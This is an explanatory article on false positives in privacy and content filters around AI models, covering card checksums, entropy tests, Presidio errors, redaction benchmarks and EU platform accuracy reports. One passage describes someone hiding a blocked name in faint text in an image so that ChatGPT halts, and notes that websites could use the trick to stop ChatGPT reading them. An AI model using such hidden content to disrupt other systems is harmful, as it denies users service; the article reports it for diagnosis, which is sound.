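| Checksum | Digits that fit a pattern | Does an arithmetic test work out? | Pass or fail | An order number that passes by chance |
| Named-entity model | A sentence | Does a model trained on labelled text classify these words as a person or place? | The text, a type and often a score | A character in a school exercise |
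| Exact matching | Words and numbers, often hashed | Does the value appear in the company's records? | The matching record | The word "price", when a customer has that surname |
| Randomness test | A long unbroken string | Are its characters more varied than in ordinary text? | A score | An identifier for a version of a program |
| Overlap test | A passage of text or code | Does a long enough stretch match a known work? | The match, sometimes with its source | Standard wording from a software license |

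Many products combine several of these methods. Microsoft's Presidio, a widely used free program for finding personal data, uses patterns to find structured items such as phone numbers and a named-entity model to find names and places. LiteLLM's *PII, PHI Masking* explains how to attach Presidio to LiteLLM, a gateway that companies use to send requests to AI models. The operator chooses whether to mask or block each type of data. By default, the filter checks both the user's text and the model's answer.

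In the guide's sample log, Presidio masks the number in "Zip code: 1334023" as a US driver's license, which looks like a mistake. The number evidently fits one of the license patterns, and the words "Zip code" before it didn't prevent the match.

The tag left in the text is the best place to start, because it shows which type of data the filter detected. An operator can count redactions by tag, read a sample of each with the surrounding text, and work first on the type with the most mistakes. LiteLLM's logs also record a confidence score for each detection. Operators can set a minimum score for all types or for particular ones, but if they don't, the filter acts on every detection, whatever its score. A minimum score helps only if wrong detections tend to score lower than right ones.

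### Card numbers and the Luhn test

A pattern for payment cards might look for any 16 digits in a row. To reduce false positives, most card detectors add the Luhn test, a checksum that card companies use to catch typing errors. It has three steps:

1. Starting from the right, double every second digit. If the result is more than 9, subtract 9.
2. Add up all the digits, including those left unchanged.
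3. The number passes if the total is divisible by 10.

In the standard test number 4111 1111 1111 1111, the 4 doubles to 8, and seven of the 1s double to 2s, adding 14. The other eight 1s stay undoubled and add 8. The total is 30, so the number passes.

For any first 15 digits, exactly one of the ten possible last digits brings the total to a multiple of 10, so one in ten random 16-digit numbers passes. If a shop's assistant writes out 10,000 random 16-digit order numbers, about 1,000 will pass as card numbers. Issuing the numbers in sequence doesn't help, since one in each block of ten still passes.

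Further rules remove more of these matches, but each can also make the filter miss a real card number. The table shows how many of the 10,000 order numbers still match after each rule, assuming that their digits are random.

| Rule added | Order numbers still flagged | Real cards it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 16 digits | 10,000 | Cards with a different number of digits |
| Luhn test | About 1,000 | Card numbers with a typing error |
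| Visa or Mastercard prefix | About 200 | Cards from other networks |
| A word such as "card" or "expires" nearby | About 20, if one order message in ten contains such a word | Card numbers sent without explanation |
| Exact match with a card on file | Almost certainly none | Cards that the company has no record of |

The prefix rule leaves a fifth of the matches because 10% of random numbers start with 4, as Visa numbers do, and another 10% start with 51 to 55 or 2221 to 2720, as Mastercard numbers do. But real order numbers are rarely random. The rule removes every match if the shop starts all its order numbers with 9 and none if it starts them with 4, so changing the format of the order numbers may be easier than changing the filter.

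Nearby words are less dependable because order confirmations often mention the card the customer paid with. If half of them do, 100 order numbers remain flagged instead of 20.

Exact matching against the cards on file removes almost all the false positives because there are so many valid card numbers. About 200 trillion 16-digit numbers pass both the Luhn test and the prefix rule. If the shop has a million cards on file, the chance that any of the 200 remaining order numbers matches one is about one in a million. But the filter would then miss a card number that a customer types for the first time. The shop can avoid this by instead comparing each suspected card number with its list of order numbers and releasing those that match. This releases all the order numbers and still catches unfamiliar cards, except in the very rare case that a card number is the same as an order number.

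### Names, company records and random strings

A named-entity model can label a name correctly and still cause a needless redaction. In one of LiteLLM's examples, a user writes that her name is Jane Doe. The filter masks the name before the main model sees it, so she receives the reply "Hello, \<PERSON>!" Hiding her own name from her protects nobody. LiteLLM has an option that restores the user's original words in the answer. Without it, an operator might look for the fault in the output filter when the input filter caused it.

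Exact matching against company records has the same weakness, because a match doesn't mean the reader shouldn't see the text. A customer who asks where her parcel is going needs to see her own address. Exact matching can also flag ordinary words, since a large customer list will include people called Price, May or Grant. Requiring two fields from the same record, such as a surname and a postcode, prevents most of these false matches, but the filter will then miss a surname disclosed on its own.

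Passwords and access keys have no fixed vocabulary, so some filters look for strings that seem random. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, calculated from the share *p* of the string that each different character makes up:

entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

The sum has one term for each distinct character in the string. A string of eight identical letters scores 0 bits, and one of eight different letters scores 3. A string of *n* characters can score at most log₂ *n* bits. With a threshold of 4.5 bits, the filter can't flag anything shorter than 23 characters, so it misses most passwords that people choose themselves.

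A lower threshold causes false positives that no adjustment can remove. Many keys consist of hexadecimal characters (the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f), as do the 40-character identifiers that programmers use for versions of their code. A random string of this kind scores about 3.7 bits on average, whether it is a secret key or a public identifier. Patterns work better for keys that begin with a fixed prefix, such as "AKIA" for one type of Amazon key or "ghp_" for one type of GitHub key. But a filter that relies on these prefixes may still hide the sample keys in a programming tutorial.

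### Numbers in mathematics lessons

*Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how these mistakes vary by type. It examines 115,620 messages from 1,000 tutoring sessions on an American platform. Before sharing the transcripts, the platform had removed personal data with Presidio and some rules of its own. It filtered stored conversations rather than live AI answers, but used the same detectors.

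The platform could not share the original text, so the researchers had to judge redactions without seeing the text they hid. They gave a language model each message with at least three messages before and after it. The model decided whether each redaction had covered personal data and, where it had, wrote an invented replacement. Three researchers checked its work on 100 transcripts and revised the instructions until at least 95% of the problems they had marked were gone. They then ran the model on all 1,000 sessions. The 95% figure is the share of marked problems that were fixed, so the model's accuracy across all the sessions remains uncertain.

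The platform's filter had redacted text in 4,648 messages, and 3,015 of these (64.87%) contained at least one redaction that the model judged not to be personal data. Four types were wrong more than 90% of the time:

| Type that the filter reported | Redactions | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| US driver's license | 941 | 99.36% |
| Course number | 1,103 | 96.65% |
| Phone number | 30 | 93.33% |
| Nationality, religion or political group | 235 | 90.64% |

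Text mistaken for driver's license numbers or course numbers accounts for about 2,000 of the roughly 3,500 wrong redactions. In one message, a student had apparently divided 9351 by 7 and written 1335.8571, and the filter hid the digits after the decimal point as a driver's license number. In another, it seems to have hidden the 180 in "180/pi" as a course number. Many of the wrongly hidden names belonged to characters in word problems.

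The same filter also missed personal data in 201 messages, including 159 names. The researchers' reconstructed examples show that detection could depend on capitalization or punctuation. Presidio caught "hey Olivia" but missed "hey olivia", and caught "Hi Alex" only when a comma followed it. A filter that hides harmless text can therefore still let personal data through.

To test whether mathematics was the cause, Zhou and colleagues marked the mathematical passages automatically. They scored each message by its share of mathematical words, phrases and expressions, then extended each passage to neighboring messages with similar meaning. These passages contained 2,539 wrong redactions and 520 pieces of real personal data, compared with 929 and 1,455 in the rest of the text. The researchers chose the cut-offs for a mathematical passage to capture as many wrong redactions and as few right ones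 as possible. This exaggerates the contrast, but they report the same direction at every cut-off they tried. They also report that 55.5% of wrong redactions were in mathematical passages, although their own counts give 73%. Both figures are well above these passages' 36.6% share of the text.

The proposed remedy is to replace Presidio with a large language model and tell it which messages are mathematical. The researchers compared this with a standard Presidio setup and two simpler prompts, one that just asked for all personal data and one that warned about numbers in mathematics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored best overall when given the labelled passages. The table shows false positives for the types where the comparison is most informative.

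| Type | Real instances | Presidio's false positives | Gemini's false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 3 | 3,386 | 16 |
| US driver's license | 2 | 344 | 0 |
| Person | 1,422 | 330 | 63 |
| Location | 121 | 153 | 5 |
| Course number | 40 | 46 | 43 |
| School grade | 103 | 2 | 22 |
| All types, including those not shown | 1,988 | 4,358 | 190 |

Gemini's precision was 89%, compared with 25% for Presidio, while their overall recall was about the same, at 76% and 75%. In mathematical passages, however, Gemini found 62% of the real personal data and Presidio found 72%. A platform whose priority is protecting children's names might not accept lower recall in exchange for higher precision.

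The labels contributed very little. Gemini's F1 score (an average of precision and recall) was 0.818 with the plainest prompt and 0.821 with the labels, while Presidio's was 0.379. The general warning about mathematics slightly lowered the scores of Gemini and Claude 4.5 Opus but raised GPT-5.2's. Nearly all of the improvement over Presidio therefore came from using a large language model. Some of it may also reflect how the benchmark was made, since a language model wrote the answer key and other language models may make the same errors.

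Switching off one or two detectors may be a much simpler fix. Dates caused 78% of Presidio's false positives, and the sessions contained only a few real dates. Switching off the date detector would have raised Presidio's precision from 25% to about 60%, and switching off the driver's license detector as well would have raised it to about 70%, with almost no loss of recall. These estimates assume that no other detector would have flagged the same numbers. They also rely on choosing the detectors after seeing which redactions were wrong, and switching off date detection would be a bad choice for medical records, where dates of birth matter. But an operator who counts redactions by tag can find this sort of improvement in an afternoon, without sending every message through a second model.

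For future work, Zhou and colleagues suggest having a language model check what a rule-based filter catches. In their data, the language model would have reviewed several thousand detections instead of 115,620 messages.

### Filters that cut an answer off

Some filters end the whole answer instead of leaving a visible gap where text was masked. In November 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that the name David Mayer stopped the chatbot. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five other names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. ChatGPT displayed a short error message and ended the session, whatever the user had asked. The names did not cause this error in OpenAI's interface for programmers, which indicates that a filter in the ChatGPT product, not the model, was responsible.

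The earliest known block probably followed a legal threat. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery, when he had actually exposed the misconduct. He threatened to sue, and the dispute ended in April 2023 when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* reports that a reader noticed Hood's name breaking ChatGPT about a month after the threat. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley, a law professor. Ars Technica infers that complaints led to the other blocks too, but the name of Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation, caused no error.

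OpenAI had few precise alternatives to blocking names. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that when the privacy group noyb complained in 2024 about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI said it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts. But blocking a name also stops every true statement about that person, and everything about other people with the same name. For example, a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list.

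Strangers could also set off the filter on purpose. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, hid "David Mayer" in faint lettering in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it read the picture. Ars Technica suggests that a website could use the same method to keep ChatGPT from reading its pages. An operator investigating an unexplained stop therefore has to check files and web pages as well as what the user typed.

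OpenAI removed the block on David Mayer by early December 2024 and said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. The block on Turley lasted until at least April 2025, when MRC Free Speech America (2025), an advocacy group, got the error message after asking ChatGPT whether it was allowed to talk about him. It is unclear whether that block is still in place in December 2026. Web search is a less drastic remedy than blocking a name. According to noyb, ChatGPT stopped repeating a false murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the subject of a later noyb complaint, once it could look up current information about him. The group suspects the false information is still in the model's training data.

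Overlap tests can also withhold an answer. Since 2022, GitHub's code assistant, Copilot, has offered a setting that compares each suggestion and the code around it with public code on GitHub. The comparison covers about 150 characters, and Copilot withholds the suggestion if it finds a match or near match. Many short pieces of code have only one sensible form, so the setting can withhold suggestions that weren't copied. GitHub later added an option to show the suggestion with links to the matching code and its license, so programmers can decide whether to use it.

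Google's Gemini models have a similar filter for prose, which ends an answer judged to be reciting existing text and returns the stop reason "RECITATION". Requiring a longer overlap to trigger such a filter reduces accidental matches but lets more edited copies through. For example, a rule that flags eight matching words in a row would block the opening of Hamlet's best-known speech, which is long out of copyright, yet a copier could evade the rule by changing every eighth word.

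To find out why harmless text is being blocked, an operator can ask the model, in separate requests, to repeat three texts: a passage from an old book, a standard software license and a paragraph that someone has just written. If only the first two are blocked, the overlap test is the likely cause, and the operator can shorten them to find the shortest length that triggers it. If the new paragraph is also blocked, the cause is probably another filter.

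## Scoring what redaction costs an answer

A customer asks a shop's support assistant about a replacement heater, and it replies, "Maria Lopez will bring your KX-2041 on 14 March." The shop's policy is to redact only staff names, so the correct output is "{NAME} will bring your KX-2041 on 14 March." A filter that redacts too widely might treat everything from "Maria" to the product code as one long name and also hide the date, leaving the customer with "{NAME} on {DATE}."

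*Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a named-entity model sometimes extended the text it marked as a person's name past a line break and into the address below.

### Characters, spans and types

The reply has 48 characters, counting spaces. The name takes up 11, and the other 37 are harmless. The wide redaction hides 43 characters in two spans (unbroken stretches of text), one of 35 characters and one of 8.

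| Measure | Correct redaction | Wide redaction |
|---|---|---|
| Precision by character | 100% | 26% |
| Recall by character | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless characters hidden | 0% | 86% |
| Precision by span, exact match | 100% | 0% |
| Recall by span, exact match | 100% | 0% |
| Precision by span, any overlap | 100% | 50% |
| Recall by span, any overlap | 100% | 100% |
| Precision for names, any overlap | 100% | 100% |
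| Precision for dates | No dates flagged | 0% |

The character scores come closest to what the customer experiences. Of the 43 hidden characters, 11 needed hiding, a precision of 26%. The filter hid 32 of the 37 harmless characters. *Surprise Masking* (2026) reports the complement of this rate, the share of other content preserved, which is 14% here.

Span scores depend on the rule for a match. Under exact matching, a detected span must have the same start and end as the span in the answer key. The stretched name then counts as both a false positive and a miss, even though the filter hid the whole name. Under overlap matching, a detected span counts as correct if it has the right type and shares any text with the span in the answer key. The stretched name is then correct, and the lost product code doesn't affect the score. If the filter had not redacted the date, it would have had perfect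 precision and recall under overlap matching while hiding 65% of the harmless text.

A compromise rule may not help. *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, includes a "fuzzy" match that requires an overlap of at least half of the shorter span. The stretched version passes because it covers the whole name, which is the shorter span here. Intersection over union, which divides the shared text by all the text in either span, works better because it gives 11/35, or 31%. *LeakageBench* (2026), which tests redaction on images of documents, normally requires 75% on the equivalent measure for areas of a page.

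Overlap matching is reasonable because people disagree about where an address or a title ends. But *Mind the Gap* (2026), which uses it, warns that the result is an optimistic upper bound for redaction. A comparison is also fair only if every system is scored by the same rule. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) scores OpenAI's detector by exact match but gives one rival credit for any overlap.

In practice, spans that extend too far may be a smaller problem than spans that are entirely wrong. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) measures how many of the harmless characters in primary-care notes each detector hides. OpenAI's detector hid 11.46% of them and another general detector, OpenMed, hid 8.25%, compared with 0.29% for the project's own Dutch model. Most of the excess came from entirely wrong spans in a few categories,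 and only a little came from spans that extended too far.

Averaging can hide errors of that kind. Suppose a filter makes 900 redactions of names, all correct, and 100 of dates, all wrong. Its pooled precision is 90%, but averaging the precision of the two types equally gives 50%, which reveals the problem. The equal average can also mislead. If nine rare types have ten redactions each, all correct, and a tenth type has 1,000 redactions, half of them wrong, the average across types is 95% and the pooled precision is 54%.

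A score can leave out types that don't occur in the answer key. *LeakageBench* averages its type scores over only the types that do occur, so in the support reply it would score names and ignore the wrongly hidden date. The benchmark also reports a score that ignores type, in which the date would count as a false positive. Counting wrong redactions by tag avoids this problem, as long as the count includes types that are absent from the answer key.

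### Weighting recall against precision

Many comparisons combine precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) into one number, the F-beta score:

F_β = (1 + β²) × *P* × *R* / (β² × *P* + *R*)

With β = 1, this is the F1 score, which gives precision and recall equal weight. The effect of β is easier to see when the formula uses counts:

F_β = (1 + β²) × right / ((1 + β²) × right + β² × missed + wrong)

At β = 2, missing a sensitive detail counts four times as much as hiding a harmless one, and at β = 0.5 it counts a quarter as much. *A Comparative Study of Light-weight Language Models for PII Masking* (2025) notes that privacy work often puts recall first, which is a reason to choose a higher β.

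The choice can reverse a ranking. The table compares two hypothetical filters on text with 100 details to hide.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly hidden | 70 | 95 |
| Missed | 30 | 5 |
| Wrongly hidden | 10 | 75 |
| Precision | 88% | 56% |
| Recall | 70% | 95% |
| F0.5 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| F1 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| F2 | 0.73 | 0.83 |

Filter A scores higher on F1, and Filter B scores higher on F2. Their scores are equal at β² = 1.72, or β of about 1.31. Switching from A to B catches 25 more details but hides 65 more harmless ones, so the operator has to decide whether one extra catch is worth 2.6 wrong redactions. The operator can't get that answer from the formula because it depends on what the details are.

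F-beta also leaves out the harmless text that the filter didn't touch. Three wrong redactions lower the score by the same amount in a one-line reply and a ten-page report, even though they may remove everything useful from the reply.

### When people disagree about what to hide

Before anyone can calculate these scores, someone has to decide what the filter should hide. Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the clear cases from the doubtful ones in *RedactionBench*, a set of 200 documents that ranges from tax forms and medical notes to server logs. Just over half are based on real documents. The labels mark some items, such as access keys, as mandatory, which means a filter should always hide them. Other items are contextual, such as a phone number that may be harmless in a public directory but private in a medical record. Everything else is safe text.

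The benchmark's R-Score uses the three labels differently:

R-Score = mandatory items hidden / (number of mandatory items + penalties)

A half-hidden mandatory item adds half a point to the top line. A contextual item adds no penalty if the filter leaves it alone or hides it completely. If the filter hides part of it, the penalty is the fraction left visible. Each stretch of safe text that the filter hides adds a penalty of 1, or 2 if it fills a whole gap of at least three characters between two labelled items.

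Suppose the name in the support reply is mandatory and the date is contextual. The correct redaction scores 1. The wide redaction hides the name, the date and one stretch of safe text, so it scores 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. Hiding the word "on" as well would have covered the whole gap between the name and the date and lowered the score to 1/(1 + 2), or 0.33.

The length of a wrongly redacted stretch doesn't affect the score unless the stretch fills a gap. Hiding the name and the word "your" would also have scored 0.5, although the customer would have lost nothing useful. An operator who wants to know how much of an answer remains still needs the character count.

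Brynjólfsson and colleagues tested 35 entries, two of which turned out to be copies of the same model. Scores on the *RedactionBench* website's leaderboard range from 0.714 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.095. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a far smaller model built for this task, came fourth with 0.578. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger general models since the test.

The project also recruited 85 American adults with university degrees and showed them excerpts from 56 of the documents. They chose what to hide without knowing the labels. On average, they hid 89.4% of mandatory items and left safe text alone 94.1% of the time, so they largely agreed with the labels in the clear cases. They hid 47.7% of contextual items on average, but some participants hid nearly all of them and others hardly any. The benchmark has no single right answer for contextual items, so the 47.7% isn't an error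 rate.

This disagreement can change a filter's measured precision severalfold. The analysis covered 590 mandatory items and 1,928 contextual ones. A filter that hid all of them and nothing else would have a precision of 100% if contextual items count as private, and 23% if they count as harmless. Weighting each item by the share of participants who hid it gives a precision of about 60%. A precision figure for a leak filter therefore means little unless it comes with the rule used to count doubtful cases. Operators can report the highest and lowest figures, or ask several people to label the same text and report the spread.

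High precision is hard to achieve when most text is harmless, even in clear cases. Participants hid 5.9% of the 5,109 units of safe text, or about 301, and about 527 of the 590 mandatory items. Their precision on clear cases would be roughly 64%, although this may be an underestimate because the method counts a completely hidden gap twice.

On the 48 documents that allowed a direct comparison, the participants' majority choices scored 0.77 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.81. People lost points mainly by redacting too much and by marking imprecisely where redactions should start and end. The comparison measures agreement with labels the benchmark's creators chose, so it is weak evidence that the models understand privacy better than people do.

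### Listing the words that must survive

An operator who can't settle every doubtful case can at least list the words an answer has to keep. In the support reply, those are the product code and the date, which the correct redaction keeps and the wide one removes.

Yashwant and colleagues measured this kind of retention alongside recall in November 2026. They generated 100 short resumes for warehouse workers, containing 900 personal details to hide and 600 business terms to keep, such as cities, employers and skills. They ran four filters on the resumes, and each filter also searched for the applicant's name, which the system already had.

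| Filter | Personal details hidden | Business terms kept | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 88.9% | 100% | 0.20 ms |
| Presidio, with three added patterns | 100% | 100% | 37.59 ms |
| Presidio for names, patterns for the rest | 100% | 100% | 30.23 ms |
| Named-entity model alone for names, patterns for the rest | 100% | 100% | 13.48 ms |

The 100 details that the pattern filter missed were all names of references, one per resume, because no pattern can recognize an unfamiliar name. A typical call to a language model took about nine seconds, and the slowest filter would add only 0.41% to that, so speed is a poor reason to accept those misses.

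The perfect retention scores are less informative. The named-entity model tagged "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person, and the filters kept the term only because Yashwant and colleagues had put such words on a stop-list. They then tested the filters on the same kind of document they had written the list for. The text was also synthetic and very uniform, with one layout, ten first names, ten surnames and three cities. The 600 terms are therefore a much smaller set repeated many times, and the researchers expect misses on real text.

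Presidio flagged far more harmless text in the tutoring messages, mostly as dates or driver's licenses. Yashwant and colleagues didn't use it to detect either, and they hid a date only if it followed a phrase such as "Date of birth".

### Judging whether the answer is still useful

A missing word can ruin some answers without affecting others. In *LLM-Redactor*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) compared whole answers rather than counting missing words. They took synthetic prompts containing personal details or passwords, replaced the sensitive parts with labels, and had a small language model answer both versions. A judge model then picked the answer that better addressed the user's question.

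| Prompts | Judge | Preferred the answer to the original prompt | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal details | Same model that wrote the answers | 78% | 50 |
| Passwords and keys | Same model that wrote the answers | 80% | 50 |
| Personal details | A model from another company | 75% | 20 |

The direction of the result is clear, but its size is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is about 65% to 87% for the 78% result, which used 50 prompts, and 53% to 89% for the 75% result, which used 20.

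A preference also doesn't measure how much worse the losing answer was. A judge may have chosen an answer because it mentioned a name, even if the other was just as helpful. Both judges were small models, with three or four billion parameters, and a model that judges its own writing may favor its own style. The test also can't separate the quality lost to over-redaction from the quality lost to correct redaction. Agyemang and colleagues define an over-redaction rate but report no figure for it, so some of the loss may come from redactions the policy required.

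Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) measure usefulness fact by fact in *RedacBench*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They collected 514 emails and essays, wrote 187 confidentiality policies, and listed 8,053 facts that a reader could learn from the texts. A redaction's "security" is the share of sensitive facts it removes, and its "utility" is the share of other facts that a reader can still learn. In the support reply, the harmless facts might be that a KX-2041 is coming and that it will arrive on 14 March. The correct redaction would then have a utility of 100%, and the wide one zero.

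Jeon and colleagues had language models redact the texts either by masking words or by rewriting them in vaguer terms.

| Redaction | Sensitive facts removed | Harmless facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, masking | 38.9% | 80.2% |
| GPT-5, one rewrite | 72.3% | 48.7% |
| GPT-5-mini, one rewrite | 63.4% | 57.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, two rewrites | 80.9% | 37.6% |
| By hand, most useful version | 62.8% | 85.2% |

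Rewriting removed many more secrets but also many more harmless facts. In one sample email, a manager recommends an employee who had worked seven days a week for about two months. After one rewrite, the email praises her "exceptional dedication" but omits the facts behind the praise. It reads smoothly, so a recipient would have no reason to suspect a redaction.

The last row suggests that better redaction could avoid much of this loss. Redaction by hand kept 85% of the harmless facts, compared with 57% for one rewrite by GPT-5-mini at about the same level of security. Jeon and colleagues did the manual work themselves and aimed for a high score, so an ordinary reviewer would probably do less well.

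These scores also come from a model judge, GPT-4.1-mini, and *RedacBench* shows that they depend heavily on which judge is used. Switching the judge to GPT-5 lowered the utility score of texts masked by GPT-4.1 from 82.0% to 36.8% and raised their security score from 36.4% to 86.6%. Stronger judges tended to require clearer evidence before counting a fact as still present in a text. All five judges ranked the methods in the same order, so the comparison between masking and rewriting is much more reliable than any single percentage.

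The score also depends on what the judge is asked. When asked about overall similarity to the original, a judge gave GPT-4.1's first rewrite 80.2 and its masked version 77.5. The masked version scored far higher on the count of facts, with 82.0 against 55.1. A general question about quality can give high scores to fluent text that has lost its content. An operator can avoid this by writing a few factual questions for each test answer, such as which product is coming and when, and having people check a sample of the judge's decisions.

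### Alternatives to blank masking

A filter that must hide text can replace it in different ways. The table shows four replacements for the names in "Maria Lopez asked Ken Ito to return the heater."

| Replacement | Resulting text | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blank mask | REDACTED asked REDACTED to return the heater. | Hides what kind of word is missing |
| Type label | {PERSON} asked {PERSON} to return the heater. | Two people look the same |
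| Numbered label | {PERSON_1} asked {PERSON_2} to return the heater. | A model may change or drop a label |
| Stand-in | Anna Bell asked Tom Price to return the heater. | A false name looks real |

For some tasks, it hardly matters what replaces the redacted text. In *Redakto*, Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) trained three language models to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, then tested them on redacted case documents. The models scored 0.84 to 0.86 on the original text, and replacing details with type labels, random strings or a uniform mask lowered the scores by at most 0.03. Type labels did slightly best, but the differences were about as large as the variation between test runs. The result is weak evidence about requests for a letter or a delivery date, because those requests need the details themselves, whereas a violation rarely depends on an applicant's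 name.

Numbered labels show which mentions refer to the same person, provided the numbering is right. Yashwant and colleagues used a scheme that gives each distinct piece of text a new number. "Andre Kowalczyk" becomes person 1 and "Andre" becomes person 2, so a model could mistake one man for two people.

Stand-ins preserve the shape of a normal sentence. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) compared them with type labels on 1,123 queries, scoring how closely each text resembled the original in meaning. Stand-ins scored 94.85% and labels 81.59%. The gap doesn't show that users got better answers, because a realistic name resembles another name more than a label does, and the test evaluated the author's own system.

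A stand-in can also mislead the model. If a user asks for restaurants near home, a false address produces recommendations for the wrong neighborhood. Jathanna's system therefore changes the house number by only two to eight in such requests, which keeps the answer useful but hides much less. For dates, *Veil-Then-Reveal* (2026) shifts every date by the same secret number of days, so the intervals between them stay correct. With a shift of 100 days, 14 March becomes 22 June. If the model adds two weeks and answers 6 July, the user's device subtracts 100 days and correctly shows 28 March. The answer to a question about the day of the week would still be wrong, because 100 is not a multiple of seven.

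Like LiteLLM's option, both systems restore the original details in the answer, and they do so on the user's device. This can completely undo a false positive. If the filter hides a harmless product code from the model, the customer still sees the code in the reply. Restoring the code doesn't help if the model needed it to answer, for example to say which spare parts fit.

Restoration also depends on the model copying each replacement exactly. *PromptGraph* (2026) leaves a label in place if the model has rewritten it, which avoids inserting the wrong person's details but leaves a gap in the answer. In *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, Beskorovainyi (2026) tested his own tool on summaries and letters that two models wrote from synthetic documents. The tool restored at least 99% of labels in British English but only 94.6% of name labels in Russian, mainly because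 Russian surnames change their endings and the tool produced the wrong forms. At that rate, if errors were independent, 43% of answers with ten name labels would contain at least one failure.

Restoring the original text works for a filter that keeps a user's own data from an outside AI company, because the user is allowed to see it. A filter that hides Maria Lopez's name from the customer can't restore the name without defeating its purpose. It can only hide less of the surrounding text. A label is also better for the customer than a fake name, because someone who reads "Anna Bell" will expect a person who doesn't exist.

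## Estimating wrong removals on large platforms

Social media companies have filtered users' posts automatically for longer than AI companies have filtered chatbot answers, and European Union law requires them to publish figures on how accurate their filters are. A platform's records, like an output filter's log, show what it removed but not which removals were wrong.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

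The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months and give the accuracy figures separately for each official EU language.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out a standard reporting template, which the largest platforms first had to use for the second half of 2025. They must state each moderation system's accuracy (the share of all its decisions that were right), precision and recall, and describe how they calculated these figures. They must also report how many users complained and how many decisions they reversed.

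Each platform chooses its own test set because the template doesn't specify which posts to test. Platforms are supposed to report all three measures "for automatically removed content", which makes sense for precision but not for recall, because the posts a filter missed are still online.

### Checking the reported figures

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports in the new format from the eight largest social platforms. The table shows the overall figures for four of the platforms. The last column is calculated from the other three columns.

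| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | About 1% or less |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |

The calculation works because every wrong decision is either a missed violation or a wrong removal. If *b* is the share of violations in the test set, missed violations make up *b* × (1 − recall) of all decisions, and wrong removals make up *b* × recall × (1/precision − 1). These two shares add up to 1 − accuracy, and solving that equation gives *b*.

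TikTok's figures are consistent with a test set in which 96% of posts broke the rules, for example a set of posts already under suspicion. A filter that removed every post in that set would have a precision of 96%, so TikTok's precision of 97.6% is weak evidence that its filter can distinguish harmful posts from harmless ones. Facebook's and YouTube's figures are consistent with a sample of ordinary posts, where high precision is much harder to achieve.

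Snapchat's precision, recall and accuracy can't all come from the same test set. With 94% precision and 95% recall, every 100 correct removals come with about 6 wrong removals and 5 missed violations, so accuracy must be at least about 90%, which is higher than the figure listed for Snapchat. The platforms may have averaged results from several systems or languages, in which case the last column is unreliable for the other platforms too. Either way, the figures are unsuitable for ranking the platforms.

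YouTube's recall of 0.15% would mean that its automated systems caught three violations in every 2,000. YouTube reported a recall of 99.96% for ads. The gap may reflect different methods of calculation. The low recall hardly affects YouTube's accuracy, because almost all the posts were harmless.

The reports also leave out required details and don't match other records. TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat broke their accuracy figures down by country instead of language, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. The DSA requires platforms to send a statement of reasons for each restriction to a public database. TikTok reported 259 million actions taken on its own initiative for breaches of its rules, but the database contains 169 million. Excluding ads, YouTube reported 30 million such actions, but the database contains 170,000. Even an outsider who knew a filter's exact precision would need a reliable count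 of removals to work out how many were wrong.

### Why successful appeals are not an error rate

Many people estimate errors from appeals instead, since platforms have published those figures for years. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers the first half of 2025, when Facebook removed 23.8 million pieces of ordinary user content in the EU. Users complained about 2.25 million removals, and Facebook restored 786,000 items. The table breaks these results down by policy. Its percentages are approximate because some complaints concerned earlier removals.

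| Policy | Removals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Removals restored after appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 2.6% | 94% | 2.5% |
| Hateful conduct | 21% | 12% | 2.5% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 14% | 55% | 7.6% |
| All policies | 9.5% | 35% | 3.3% |

Facebook restored the same share of removals under its cybersecurity and hateful conduct policies. But people whose posts it removed as hateful appealed far more often and usually lost, so the success rate of appeals makes the cybersecurity filter look eight times worse than the hateful conduct filter.

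The share of removals restored is a better measure, but it counts only known errors. Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts, users appeal 3% of the removals, and the platform restores 40% of the appealed posts. That gives 12,000 known errors, or 1.2% of removals. Even if the platform decided every appeal correctly, the true number of wrong removals could be anywhere from 12,000 to 982,000, because nobody has checked the 970,000 removals that users didn't appeal.

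The known errors depend on how many affected users appeal and how well the platform handles their appeals:

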